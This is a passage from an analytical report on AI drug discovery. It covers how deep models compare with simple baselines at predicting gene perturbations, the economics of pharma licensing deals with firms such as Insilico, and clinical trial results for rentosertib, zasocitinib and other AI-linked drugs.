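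*Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, *Nature Methods*, 2025) tested seven deep learning models, including five foundation models that had learned from the gene activity of millions of cells. The first experiment used data from leukaemia cells in which a laboratory had increased the activity of 100 single genes and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on the data for all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the results for the other 62 pairs. The researchers repeated this with five random splits and measured the error on the 1,000 most active genes.

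The competition was a sum. To predict the effect of boosting genes A and B together, it adds their separate effects:

prediction = activity with A + activity with B − activity in unaltered cells

Every deep model had a substantially larger error than this formula, which uses no data on pairs. The formula can't predict when two genes together do more or less than the sum of their separate effects, but the deep models were no better at finding those cases than a baseline that always predicts no change.

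A second experiment tested whether the models could predict the effect of altering single genes that were not altered in their training data. None of the models consistently beat a simple linear model, or even always predicting the average of the training results. The best method overall was a linear model first trained on gene-switching experiments in a different cell line. Training on experiments with altered cells therefore helped much more than training on millions of measurements of undisturbed cells, which is encouraging for companies that run such experiments.

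Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues were careful to ask the models' developers to review the study's code. The study used only four datasets, but studies by other groups got similar results. These include *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, by Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) of Pfizer, and *Systema*, which covered ten datasets.

Defenders of deep learning reply that the scoring is unfair. Most genes barely respond to any one change, so simply predicting the average earns a good score. *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* compared 13 scoring methods on 14 datasets. Deep models beat both the average and linear models on scores that give more weight to the genes that do respond, or that check whether a prediction matches its own experiment better than it matches others.

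The most detailed reply comes from GenBio AI, a company that builds biological foundation models. *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction* (Cole, Huizing and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 600 models. It found no clear benefit on the gene-pair dataset, but clear differences on a larger one with about 2,000 altered genes in each of four cell lines. In one cell line, the best single model closed 77% of the gap between predicting the average and the limit set by experimental error. That model used databases of protein interactions. To predict the effect of altering an untested gene, it averaged the results for the tested genes with the most similar interactions. More elaborate ways of predicting from the same information did no better, but combining several foundation models gave the best results.

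The look-up method is a modest success for AI, closer to finding a good comparison than to simulating a cell. *The Delta Gap* (2026) found that a similar method scored 0.21 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and would have scored 0.59 if it had been given the tested genes that actually behaved most like the untested one. Results were weaker for drugs than for genes. When Cole and colleagues predicted how much each gene's activity would change after treatment with an unfamiliar compound, no model convincingly beat the simple controls, though some did better at predicting which genes would respond.

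*Where Simple Baselines Fail*, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, explains part of the disagreement. Simple rules nearly solved about 40% of the cases it examined, leaving little for a better model to add. Other cases contained a repeatable signal that the rules missed. Averaging the two kinds together hides any advantage a better model has on the second. New models still struggle to beat both simple baselines and other trained models. *OCCAM* (2026), which introduces a new model, reports that it came first in eight of 12 comparisons with other trained models, but in only five once simple baselines were included.

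### A contest on unfamiliar cells

The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, runs a yearly contest that avoids some of these disputes because entrants can't see the answers. After the first contest, the institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* concluded that models did not yet consistently beat naive baselines on every measure. The winning team had added simple statistics to its neural network. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) describes how a method from 1970 finished 15th out of more than 300 final entries.

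The 2026 contest was harder because teams had to predict the effect of turning down 300 genes in cell lines for which they had seen only unaltered cells. They could train on any other data they had. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that this task is closer to what biologists need, because many cells of medical interest are rare or won't grow outside the body.

Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, won Arc's virtual cell competition with a score of 0.440, according to DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026). Two independent researchers came second as FlowState, with 0.335. Xaira Therapeutics, a startup that launched in 2024 with more than $1 billion, came third with 0.326. Xaira had a foundation model trained on more than 37 million cells, but it combined the model's predictions with earlier experiments and then corrected the result statistically.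 The other leading teams whose methods are known also started with real results from other cells and adjusted them. They could do this because earlier public experiments had covered nearly all of the 300 genes in other cell lines.

The result is mixed evidence for investors who are paying for private data. Illumina won by a large margin and credits the win to its Billion Cell Atlas, which covers more than 200 cell lines (Illumina, 2026). But FlowState, which used only public data from 128 studies and spent much of its effort making them comparable, beat a company with a large private collection.

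Arc's analysis of the leading models found that they mostly predicted responses that different cells share. When the same gene was turned down in different cell lines, the real responses had a similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.77 to 0.89 for the predicted ones. The models also predicted too much change. A typical experiment altered the activity of 22 to 44 genes, but Illumina's model predicted changes in about 500. David Burke, an adviser to Arc, said the models so far add little to a measurement from another cell line. Companies still have to run experiments to learn why a gene matters in one diseased tissue and not in another.

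### A better test or more tests

Even a perfect virtual cell would be only as useful as the real cell it imitates. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) examines how well a laboratory test has to predict results in people. It defines a test's predictive validity as the correlation between a drug candidate's score in the test and its result in patients. At 1, the test would rank candidates exactly as trials would, and at 0 it would be no better than chance.

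In their model, raising this correlation by 0.1 often helps more than testing ten times as many candidates. The table shows the share of selected candidates that would succeed in patients if 1% of all candidates would, using their assumption that both scores follow a normal distribution.

| Correlation with results in patients | Best 1 in 1,000 selected | Best 1 in 10,000 | Best 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
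| 0.1 | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| 0.24 | 6% | 8% | 12% |
| 0.4 | 14% | 21% | 35% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 34% | 57% |

When a test with a correlation of 0.4 is used to pick the best of 1,000 candidates, the success rate is 14%. Testing ten times as many candidates raises it to 21%, while improving the correlation to 0.5 raises it to 23% with no extra candidates. With a very poor test, even a thousandfold increase in candidates barely raises the success rate. Adding more mediocre tests doesn't fully make up for the lack of a good one either. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, finding one candidate that works requires screening 14 with a single test at a correlation of 0.9, but 70 with three tests in a row at 0.6.

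The same arithmetic applies to simulations. Suppose a virtual cell's predictions have a correlation of 0.6 with results in real cells, and results in real cells have a correlation of 0.4 with results in patients. If the errors are independent, the correlation between the predictions and results in patients is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. A company could then screen a million candidates by computer and have a 12% success rate among those it selects, slightly lower than if it had tested 1,000 in real cells.

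Scannell and Bosley suggest that diseases with good laboratory models tend to get good treatments soon, leaving researchers to work on diseases with worse models. This could help explain why drugs became more expensive to develop even as laboratory tools improved enormously. The idea remains a hypothesis because companies rarely know how well their own tests predict results in patients. Measuring this would require patient results for many drug candidates, including ones that scored badly and never reached a trial.

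## What pharmaceutical companies pay for

Drug companies are buying AI drug discovery before anyone has shown that it makes drugs more likely to work in patients. At BioShanghai Week, an industry event held from 17 to 20 September 2026, Ren told the opening forum that everyone at Insilico was "a bit nervous" about the Phase 3 trial of its lung drug, 林 reported. Tian Zhenglong, a deputy head of Shanghai Pharma's central research institute, also speaking there, said AI drugs would only really mean something once they passed Phase 3.

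Huang Xiaolu, the founder of Natural Constant, told the same forum that drug companies are most willing to pay for "certainty" at Phase 2, when they decide whether to fund Phase 3. His company is building a tool for that decision, so this is partly a sales pitch, but the potential savings support his claim. At Chancellor's rates, 45% of the drugs that enter Phase 3 fail. A tool that predicted half of those failures, without rejecting any good drugs, would save about $20 million for every drug that passes Phase 2, but no tool has yet been shown to do this.

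Tang Fei of Hutchmed called lack of trust the main obstacle to adopting AI, and Zhang Peng of DP Technology said that scientists accept a computed result only after a laboratory test confirms it. A molecule with laboratory data is therefore easier to sell than a prediction. Software can still sell if it runs on the customer's own machines, and Innovent's AI head, Chen Shan, said that such installations could bring long-term repeat purchases.

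### Software, joint research and licences

Eli Lilly has made all the main types of deal with Insilico. It signed a software deal in 2023 and a $100 million research collaboration in 2025, then licensed drug candidates in March 2026, according to *对话英矽智能首席执行官任峰* (陈, 2026). The 2026 agreement, which also covers new research, is worth up to about $2.75 billion.

With a software licence, the drug company pays a fee, usually yearly, runs the models itself and normally owns whatever molecules it finds.

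In a joint discovery contract, the partners agree on targets or a disease, and the AI company looks for molecules. There may be no molecule when they sign. According to the law firm Fangda Partners, Insilico's agreement with SK Biopharmaceuticals has Insilico discover, design and improve drugs for diseases involving the immune and nervous systems, while SK handles late-stage development and sales.

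A licence to a finished candidate starts later, after the AI company has made the molecule and tested it in cells and animals. The company sells the right to develop and market the molecule, either worldwide or in certain countries. The buyer can inspect the data first, so it usually pays more on signing.

In both joint discovery and licensing, the pharmaceutical company starts with an upfront payment. It then pays research fees, often quarterly, if the AI company still has work to do. Milestone payments fall due when a drug reaches an agreed stage, such as the start of Phase 2 or approval in the United States, and when yearly sales pass certain thresholds. Once the drug is on the market, the AI company also receives royalties, a percentage of sales, usually until the patents run out. The headline value normally excludes royalties because nobody knows how large they will be.

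### From headline value to expected income

Suppose a startup licenses out one drug candidate for a headline value of $1 billion, just before the candidate's final animal studies. The chances in the table combine Sertkaya's 68% for nonclinical work with Chancellor's rates for the trials and review. The sales milestones are harder to estimate, so the example assumes that an approved drug earns a fifth of them on average.

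| Payment | Amount | Chance of receiving it | Expected income |
|---|---|---|---|
| On signing | $50 million | 100% | $50.0 million |
| Start of Phase 1 | $10 million | 68.0% | $6.8 million |
| Start of Phase 2 | $20 million | 32.2% | $6.4 million |
| Start of Phase 3 | $50 million | 9.0% | $4.5 million |
| Approval | $120 million | 4.5% | $5.5 million |
| Sales milestones | $750 million | 0.9% | $6.8 million |
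| Total | $1,000 million | – | $80.0 million |

The startup can expect to receive 8% of the headline value. The upfront payment is 5% of the headline value but more than 60% of the expected income. The $950 million of milestone payments is worth about $30 million on average. Much of that money would arrive more than ten years from now, so at a discount rate of 10%, it is worth about $15 million today.

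Most such startups would receive less than even the $80 million average. In 32% of cases the drug never reaches a trial and the startup keeps only the $50 million. It receives $60 million in 36% of cases, $80 million in 23%, and $130 million or more in the remaining 9%.

If the approved drug sold $1 billion a year for ten years and the royalty were 6%, the startup would collect $600 million in royalties. After allowing for the chance of failure, the expected amount would be $27 million, nearly as much as all the milestones together.

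A joint discovery contract is worth less because the molecule doesn't exist yet. In the 2010 Eli Lilly model behind the industry's usual cost figures, only about half of projects get from a target to a candidate. At that rate, the expected milestone payments would fall from $30 million to about $15 million, and the startup would wait longer for them.

If AI doubled the Phase 2 success rate in this example to 56%, the startup's expected income would rise from $80 million to $97 million, or from $107 million to $151 million with royalties. The buyer, which owns the drug, would keep most of the gain. A startup that believes its molecules are much better than average therefore has reason to accept a smaller upfront payment in return for higher royalties, or to keep the drug, though few can afford to do either for every programme.

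### Insilico's $7.3 billion

Insilico's 2026 deals are a good test of this arithmetic because the company is listed and publishes its accounts. *直击业绩会* (甄, 2026) dates all $7.3 billion in contract value to the first half of the year, when revenue was $106 million. That revenue was about 1.5% of the contracts' value, and some of it may have come from older contracts. Lilly (up to $2.75 billion) and SK (up to $2.5 billion) account for 72% of the total. Servier's contract is worth up to about $888 million.

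Most of the revenue came from upfront payments. Drug discovery and pipeline work brought in $103.1 million, or 97% of the total, while software brought in only $2.7 million. Ren told investors in August that upfront payments were the main source of income and would remain so in the second half. The exact share from upfront payments is unclear because the $103.1 million can also include research fees and milestone payments.

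Lilly's upfront payment of $115 million was larger than Insilico's revenue for the half-year, so Insilico can't have counted all of it as revenue yet. Under accounting rules, companies generally record a payment for research over the period in which they do the work. Some of Lilly's money will probably appear as revenue later, which fits Ren's forecast.

Without these payments, the $35.5 million profit would have been a loss. Subtracting profit from revenue implies net costs of about $70 million for the half-year, including $49 million for research and development. Insilico has signed contracts worth about $11 billion since 2021. If their milestones paid out at the same rate as in the example, they would bring in roughly $330 million over about 15 years. That is about $22 million a year, or around a sixth of current annual costs. The real payment schedules will differ, and royalties would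 be extra, but Insilico has to keep signing new deals or earn much more from its drugs than the averages suggest.

Ren hopes milestone payments will eventually exceed upfront payments and make income steadier. He acknowledges that this requires many deals, since one or two can't produce regular milestone payments. Insilico had $585 million in cash and investments at the end of June, enough to cover about four years of such costs with no income.

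Insilico's income has been unsteady so far. China Daily (2026) reported in April that its revenue had fallen to $56.2 million and that it had made an adjusted net loss of $43.8 million, while its rival XtalPi had made an adjusted profit of 258.2 million yuan. Within months their positions had partly reversed. XtalPi (2026) reported revenue of 393.6 million yuan (about $59 million) for the first half, down 24% from 517.1 million a year before. The Chinese version of its results attributes the change mainly to a large drug licence counted in the earlier period. Neither company's science is likely to have changed that much in a year, but a single licence can determine whether either one reports a good half-year.

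Software income is steadier but harder to expand. Insilico's managers told investors that, judging by foreign companies, income from software licences might be hard to raise above $100 million a year. That ceiling seems too low, since the American company Schrödinger, which sells the physics simulation FEP+, had about $180 million of software revenue in 2024. But Schrödinger has been building that business since 1990, and its software revenue is still less than half the $380 million that would justify Chai's valuation at ten times revenue.

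Insilico is instead trying to sell its skill at training AI models. Its MMAI Gym service, which trains and tests other organisations' models on drug discovery tasks, started in early 2026 and had earned several million dollars by August. In September the company signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to develop biology models, according to Yicai Global's *Insilico Jumps After Signing Deal to Develop Biology AI Models* (2026). The contract is worth several times Insilico's software revenue for the first half of 2026.

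Insilico's shares rose on the news. In July they had fallen by more than 4% after the company announced a partnership with Takeda worth more than $600 million, National Business Daily reported. Two days of trading are weak evidence, especially when technology shares were volatile all year, but investors seem to be judging deals by more than their headline value. Chen Chen, who leads China healthcare research at UBS Securities, said in Yicai Global's *UBS Is Bullish on Biotech, CRO, AIDD in China* (2026) that investors now focus on whether innovation turns into revenue, profit and cash flow.

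### What the partnerships say about demand

The table compares contracts whose terms are public. The headline values include the upfront payments but not royalties.

| Buyer | Supplier | Date | What the buyer gets | Upfront | Headline value | Upfront share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eli Lilly | Isomorphic | January 2024 | Small molecules for several targets | $45 million | $1.75 billion | 2.6% |
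| Novartis | Isomorphic | January 2024 | Small molecules for three targets | $37.5 million | $1.24 billion | 3.0% |
| AstraZeneca | CSPC | June 2025 | Candidates for several targets | $110 million | $5.33 billion | 2.1% |
| DoveTree | XtalPi | August 2025 | Candidates for several targets | $100 million, in two parts | $5.99 billion | 1.7% |
| Eli Lilly | Insilico | March 2026 | Existing candidates and new research | $115 million | $2.75 billion | 4.2% |
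| Boulevard Bio | Metis TechBio | June 2026 | One cancer drug candidate | $20 million | $1.62 billion | 1.2% |

Together the buyers committed 2.3% of the deals' headline value upfront. These sums are significant for the sellers but small for a large drug company. Lilly spent about $11 billion on research and development in 2024, so its payment to Insilico was about 1% of a year's budget. The payment gives Lilly a chance to own some good drugs, and it can stop if they disappoint.

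Novartis paid Isomorphic $12.5 million upfront per target, close to the 2010 Lilly model's estimate of $13.5 million for taking one conventional project from target to candidate. Novartis also agreed to cover some research costs and to pay a large bonus if the drugs succeed. Its payments before any success were therefore roughly the normal price of the work, with nothing extra for a higher success rate.

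Novartis's decision to expand its deal with Isomorphic is better evidence of demand. In February 2025, after a year of working with Isomorphic, it added up to three more programmes on the same terms. Its scientists presumably liked the molecules, but they could not yet know whether those molecules would help patients, since none had entered a trial. Merck also partnered with Isomorphic in November 2026, which is further evidence that large companies want access to its technology, but not evidence of clinical benefit.

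A deal with Lilly is weaker evidence because Lilly buys from most of the leading suppliers, including Isomorphic, Insilico, XtalPi and Chai. It evidently thinks the field is worth exploring but hasn't settled on one supplier. Under an agreement announced in January 2026, Lilly uses Chai's software to design antibodies and other biological drugs, and Chai builds a model for Lilly trained on Lilly's data. The price isn't public. Sharing data suggests a fair amount of trust, but a model that only Lilly can use won't necessarily help Chai's other customers.

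Boltz has partnerships with six of the 20 largest drug companies, which is a wide reach for a young company, though the count may include small pilots as well as large contracts. Anyone can run Boltz-2 for free, so paying customers must want something more, perhaps technical support or a version trained on their own data.

破茧Bio (2026) reports in *AI制药的火，烧到了“产业中游”* that AbbVie signed a multi-year agreement with Iambic in September. That autumn, Lilly's TuneLab, which gives smaller companies access to Lilly's AI models, also added GenScript, Twist Bioscience and Ginkgo Bioworks, which make proteins or DNA or run laboratory tests. 破茧Bio argues that demand has spread from companies that design molecules to those that check them, which makes sense given what Zhang Peng said about scientists and computed results.

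Insilico's managers also said they had turned down projects because they didn't have enough staff. If so, its revenue understates demand, but managers have an incentive to tell shareholders that demand is strong.

Large foreign companies used to hire AI firms mostly to design better molecules for known targets, for instance to make an existing type of drug less toxic, Ren said in *AI制药行业已进入“下半场”* (2026). Some now want help finding new targets, which is harder and less proven because structure models do worst on unfamiliar proteins. Chinese drug companies are more cautious, he told investors, and care most about controlling risk and moving quickly through trials.

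Ren treats drug companies' willingness to pay as one sign that an AI company's technology is good. It is a reasonable sign of quality in early research, where buyers can inspect the molecules and repeat the experiments. It is a much weaker sign of success in patients, because buyers have no more Phase 3 results than anyone else.

### Why they buy in China

Many of these suppliers are Chinese, and their deals are part of a much larger trade. John Arbuckle of J.P. Morgan told BioShanghai Week that Chinese drugmakers had signed about 100 cross-border deals worth about $100 billion in the first half of 2026, with only $5 billion of that upfront, Yicai Global reported. He compared that with 158 deals worth $136 billion in all of 2025. HSBC counted 169 licensing deals worth $93 billion in the first five months of 2026, 87% more by value than a year earlier, according to Zhang. HSBC may have included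 more small deals, which would explain why its count is much higher but its dollar total is similar.

Most of J.P. Morgan's total is not for AI drug discovery. Insilico's $7.3 billion would be about 7% of it, and part of that $7.3 billion came from Chinese customers. The figures mainly show growing demand for Chinese drugs, regardless of how they were discovered.

Pharmaceutical companies buy drug candidates partly because patents on their existing drugs are expiring. Citeline's *Highlights from BIO International 2026* (2026) puts the sales at risk at $500 billion and describes the companies as "buying time, not just assets". A candidate that is ready for trials can save a buyer several years, and China has many such candidates. Allan Gabor of the investment firm Advent International, citing McKinsey, told an event in Shanghai that China now accounts for about 30% of drugs in development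 worldwide, up from 2% in 2015. He also warned that patients' results matter more than the number of drugs.

Cost is another reason. Discovery in China costs 20% to 30% as much as in the United States, according to BCG's *China's Next Leap in Biopharma Innovation* (2026). Early trials are cheaper too. Ren told 陈 that foreign companies have begun bringing their own drugs to China for Phase 1 and taking them back to the United States for Phase 2.

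Lower discovery costs in China make it hard to tell how much foreign buyers are paying for AI. If discovery there costs a quarter of the American price, a project that would cost $13.5 million in the United States costs about $3.4 million in China, even without AI. When a foreign company licenses a molecule from Insilico or CSPC, it pays a single price for the benefits of both the software and fast, cheap Chinese chemistry.

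Arbuckle and Ren both say that Chinese companies now offer new drugs rather than improved copies. Both have an interest in that view, since Arbuckle's bank advises on such deals and Ren's company signs them. But Sami (2026) reports in *Chinese biotechs gain leverage as partners in dealmaking* that multinational executives at a Shanghai conference in April also said Chinese biotechs were gaining bargaining power.

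AstraZeneca has bought more over time from CSPC, a large Chinese drugmaker based in Shijiazhuang. In October 2024 it paid $100 million upfront for one experimental heart drug. In June 2025 it agreed to pay for research in which CSPC uses AI to look for new oral drugs for chronic diseases, and AstraZeneca can license the candidates it likes. The June agreement is worth up to $5.33 billion, but more than two thirds of that is sales milestones, which are due only if the drugs sell very well.

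In January 2026 AstraZeneca paid CSPC another $1.2 billion upfront, this time for long-acting obesity drugs and related research. That is nearly a quarter of the $5 billion J.P. Morgan counted for all Chinese companies in the half-year. CSPC says an AI platform helped design the drugs, but the most advanced one was close to trials and belonged to a class that already earns other companies tens of billions of dollars a year. The upfront payment was about 11 times what AstraZeneca had paid upfront for AI research on drugs that didn't exist yet.

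XtalPi sells mostly research services, combining AI with laboratory robots. China Daily's *AI-enabled pharmaceutical R&D market growing quickly* quotes industry experts who say this model leaves the risk of failed trials with the customer. That is true when the customer pays a simple service fee, but about 98% of the DoveTree contract's value depends on later milestones, so XtalPi bears some of the risk. DoveTree is also a young American company, founded by the chemist Gregory Verdine, rather than an established drugmaker, so the milestone payments depend on its ability to raise money as well as on the drugs. Metis faces the same risk with Boulevard Bio, which relies on the New York investment firm Deerfield.

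### American restrictions

The United States may make such deals harder. In September 2025 the New York Times reported on a draft executive order that would have required the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States to review licences for experimental Chinese drugs on national security grounds. The draft also proposed closer FDA scrutiny of trial data from China. Reviews would delay deals and might block some, and tougher rules on data would give companies less reason to run Phase 1 trials in China.

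The BIOSECURE Act, which became law in December 2025, restricts federal agencies from buying from or contracting with companies that use equipment or services from listed Chinese biotechnology firms. This threatens a service supplier more than a company that sells the rights to a finished molecule, so XtalPi would be more exposed than CSPC if both were added to the list.

Washington's scrutiny was growing by July 2026, and Zhang also links it to a Biotech Investment National Security Act. Limits on investment would most affect deals like the one between Metis and Boulevard, in which American investors fund a new company to take over a Chinese drug.

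Any restriction would have to define "Chinese company", and AI drug discovery firms are hard to classify. Insilico is listed in Hong Kong, does its core research in Shanghai and issues press releases from Cambridge, Massachusetts. Metis operates in both China and the United States.

The threat had not stopped the deals by late 2026. It may have sped some of them up, if buyers hurried to sign before the rules changed. A ban on new licences would do limited damage to existing contracts, since most of their expected value is in upfront payments. It would hurt Insilico more, because the company relies on new upfront payments to cover its costs and Lilly is its largest disclosed customer.

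## What clinical trials of AI-discovered drugs have shown

By early December 2026, the FDA had not approved any new drug whose target or molecule came from AI. The closest candidate, a psoriasis pill called zasocitinib, has done very well in Phase 3, but the research head of the company that discovered it objects to calling it an AI drug. Insilico's rentosertib has the strongest claim to being called an AI drug, and its published evidence of benefit covers 71 patients over 12 weeks.

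### What counts as an AI-discovered drug

Neither the FDA nor ClinicalTrials.gov, the main American register of trials, records whether a company used AI to discover a drug, so anyone who counts AI-discovered drugs has to choose a definition. The term can mean that AI found the target, designed the molecule, or found a new use for an existing drug. Some people also apply it to molecules that came mostly from physics simulation rather than machine learning.

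| Drug | Disease | What AI or simulation contributed | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib (Insilico) | Lung scarring | AI found the target and designed the molecule | Phase 3 |
| GB-0895 (Generate) | Severe asthma | AI improved an antibody against a known target | Phase 3 |
| GLP-1 pill (MindRank) | Obesity | AI designed a molecule for a known target | Phase 3 |
| Zasocitinib (Takeda) | Psoriasis | Physics simulation and machine learning helped design a molecule for a known target | FDA review |
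| VRG50635 (Verge) | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | AI found the target | Stopped |
| ENV-294 (Enveda) | Eczema | AI helped find the plant molecule it started from | In trials |
| REC-4881 (Recursion) | Inherited bowel polyps | AI found a new use for an existing drug | Phase 1b/2 |
| REC-994 (Recursion) | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | AI found a new use for an existing compound | Stopped |

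Only rentosertib meets the strictest definition of an AI-discovered drug, which requires AI to have both found the target and designed the molecule. If the definition includes every drug whose molecule AI designed or improved, the count is three, or four with zasocitinib. Adding VRG50635 and ENV-294 brings the total to six, and adding Recursion's two repurposed drugs brings it to eight.

A sensible definition of an AI-discovered drug includes any drug for which researchers used machine learning to choose the target or to find or design the molecule, and counts repurposed drugs separately. Researchers usually know a lot about the safety of an existing drug, so it is more likely to pass Phase 1. Including repurposed drugs would also raise the number of approvals. In early 2020 the British company BenevolentAI used AI to identify baricitinib, an arthritis pill, as a possible treatment for COVID-19,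 and the FDA fully approved it for that use in 2022.

Published counts of the whole field vary for the same reason. Fortune (2025) reported that the consulting firm BCG had counted 75 AI-discovered drugs and vaccines that had entered trials. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) cites an analysis presented at ASCO, a large American cancer conference, that found 117 "AI-enabled" drugs from 63 companies. It also cites the trade tracker Medspark, which counted more than 173 in early 2026, up from about two dozen in late 2023.

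That sevenfold growth is probably not real. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) counted 24 drugs that had completed Phase 1 by December 2023. Medspark's "two dozen" may be the same 24, in which case it leaves out every drug that was still in Phase 1 at the time. Repurposed drugs also fell from most of the AI pipeline before 2020 to about 15% of it by 2023.

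### Rentosertib

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis scars and stiffens the lungs. Even with existing drugs, patients typically live two to four years after diagnosis, PharmaVoice reports. Insilico's software analysed gene activity and identified TNIK, a protein that helps drive scarring, as a target. A generative model then designed molecules to block it, according to *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery*.

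Insilico tested rentosertib at 21 sites in China, according to Fierce Biotech's *Insilico's AI-designed med tied to respiratory health improvements*. The company randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, and neither patients nor doctors knew which treatment each patient was getting. Patients could stay on their usual lung medicines. The trial mainly tested safety but also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a patient can blow out after a deep breath. Insilico and its collaborators published the results in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025.

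| Group | Patients | Average change in lung capacity | Patients with any adverse event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | −20.3 mL | 71% |
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | −27.0 mL | 72% |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | +19.7 mL | 83% |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | +98.4 mL | 83% |

Lung capacity normally falls in this disease, so a gain of 98.4 mL is striking, but it is uncertain because each group had fewer than 20 patients. The 95% confidence interval runs from 11 to 186 mL for the highest dose and from −116 to 76 mL for placebo. The difference between the two groups is 119 mL, and combining their intervals gives a range of roughly −10 to 250 mL for that difference. The drug probably had a real benefit, but the results are also consistent with no effect.

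Two of the groups took the same total daily dose, 60 mg, but had quite different results. Taking it all at once may work better because it produces a higher peak in the blood. The 98.4 mL gain may also have been partly luck. The average gain across the two groups was 59 mL, which is 79 mL more than placebo.

The published results were less impressive than those Insilico first announced in November 2024. The company said then that lung capacity had improved at every dose, GEN reported, but in the published results it fell slightly in the lowest-dose group. Insilico also originally reported a decline of 62.3 mL on placebo, three times the published figure. The revision, presumably due to a different method of analysis, reduced the drug's advantage over placebo from 161 mL to 119 mL.

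Other measurements gave the drug some support. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that patients on the highest dose had lower blood levels of COL1A1 and FAP, two markers of scarring. Lower levels would be expected if blocking TNIK slows the disease. Patients on this dose also reported less trouble from coughing, although AJMC described the overall quality-of-life data as "largely inconclusive".

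Side effects included liver problems, diarrhoea and low potassium, which *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes as rare. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment. Twelve weeks is too short to tell how often they would occur in patients who take the drug for years.

Insilico Medicine called the trial the industry's "first proof-of-concept clinical validation" of AI drug discovery. "Proof of concept" is fair in the usual sense of a result good enough to justify a larger trial, which began in September 2026. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, the new trial will compare rentosertib with placebo for a year in about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres, and the trial registry lists October 2029 as the expected date for the main results.

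If half the patients get the drug and their results vary as much as in Phase 2a, a trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 57 mL. Results will probably vary more over a year, but a real benefit should also have time to grow. The trial is therefore large enough to show whether the drug has an effect close to 119 mL. It won't show how well the drug works outside China, although Insilico also planned a 60-patient Phase 2a trial in the United States.

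### Zasocitinib

Zasocitinib blocks TYK2, an enzyme that passes on signals in the immune system. Nimbus Therapeutics discovered it with the help of Schrödinger's simulation software, and Takeda now owns it. Takeda compared it with placebo and with apremilast, an older psoriasis pill, in two Phase 3 trials with 693 and 1,108 patients (Atta, *Once-Daily Pill Zasocitinib Clears Psoriasis at Toughest Sites*, 2026). The table gives the 16-week results from PharmaShots' *Takeda Presents P-III (LATITUDE) Studies Data on Zasocitinib in Plaque Psoriasis* (2026).

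| Result | Trial | Zasocitinib | Apremilast | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear or almost clear skin | 693 patients | 71.4% | 32.1% | 10.7% |
| Clear or almost clear skin | 1,108 patients | 69.2% | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Completely clear skin | 693 patients | 33.4% | 2.9% | 0.7% |
| Completely clear skin | 1,108 patients | 25.2% | 4.3% | 1.1% |

These effects are large and nearly the same in two independent trials. More than 90% of the patients who responded still had the benefit at week 60. Takeda reported in a release carried by Mynewsdesk that the drug was generally well tolerated and that the trials met all 44 of their ranked secondary goals.

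The FDA is giving zasocitinib a priority review and should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Europe's regulator is also reviewing it.

If the FDA approves zasocitinib, many people will call it the first AI drug. Nimbus, which identified the compound in 2020, used physics simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Its head of research, Peter Tummino, told PharmaVoice that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use", though he told Pharmaceutical Executive in 2025 that Nimbus combines its physics-based methods with AI and machine learning. Takeda's programme leader, Graham Heap, described the design process in Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry*, whose title does credit AI.

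Tummino's description seems more accurate. Zasocitinib is good evidence for designing drugs by computer, but its design relied heavily on physics simulation and predates most of the models behind today's funding rounds. It may still strengthen the case for those models, because if simulation can help chemists find a better drug, a model that predicts binding about as well in a fraction of the time should be able to do the same.

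The best evidence that the design mattered comes from a third trial, which compared zasocitinib with deucravacitinib, a Bristol Myers Squibb pill that also blocks TYK2 and has been on sale since 2022. After 16 weeks, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, compared with 13.9% on deucravacitinib, according to the trial's principal investigator, Stein Gold (2026), in *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*.

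Because both drugs act on the same target, the gap must come from the molecules or their doses. Stein Gold attributes it to zasocitinib's greater selectivity for TYK2 and to how long it blocks IL-23, an immune signal that drives psoriasis. Shaywitz points out that some drugs aimed at the right target fail because too little of the drug reaches it. Better molecules could rescue some of those programmes. But a later drug often beats the first one in its class without AI, since its designers can learn from the earlier drug's results. A single comparison can't separate that advantage from the benefit of simulation.

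### Other drugs for known targets

Generate Biomedicines used AI to improve GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma, so that patients would need an injection only every six months. In a Phase 1 trial with 96 patients, the drug had a half-life of about 89 days, IntuitionLabs reports. About a quarter of a dose would therefore remain in the body after six months, which makes the schedule plausible. Generate is now running two Phase 3 trials, each planned to include 786 people, and the trial registry lists the main results as expected in late 2028 or early 2029.

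GB-0895 blocks the immune signal TSLP, as the approved asthma drug tezepelumab already does, and MindRank's GLP-1 pill also acts on a proven target. Success in Phase 3 would show that AI had helped make a convenient drug, perhaps faster or more cheaply, but would provide little evidence about whether AI can find new ways to treat disease.

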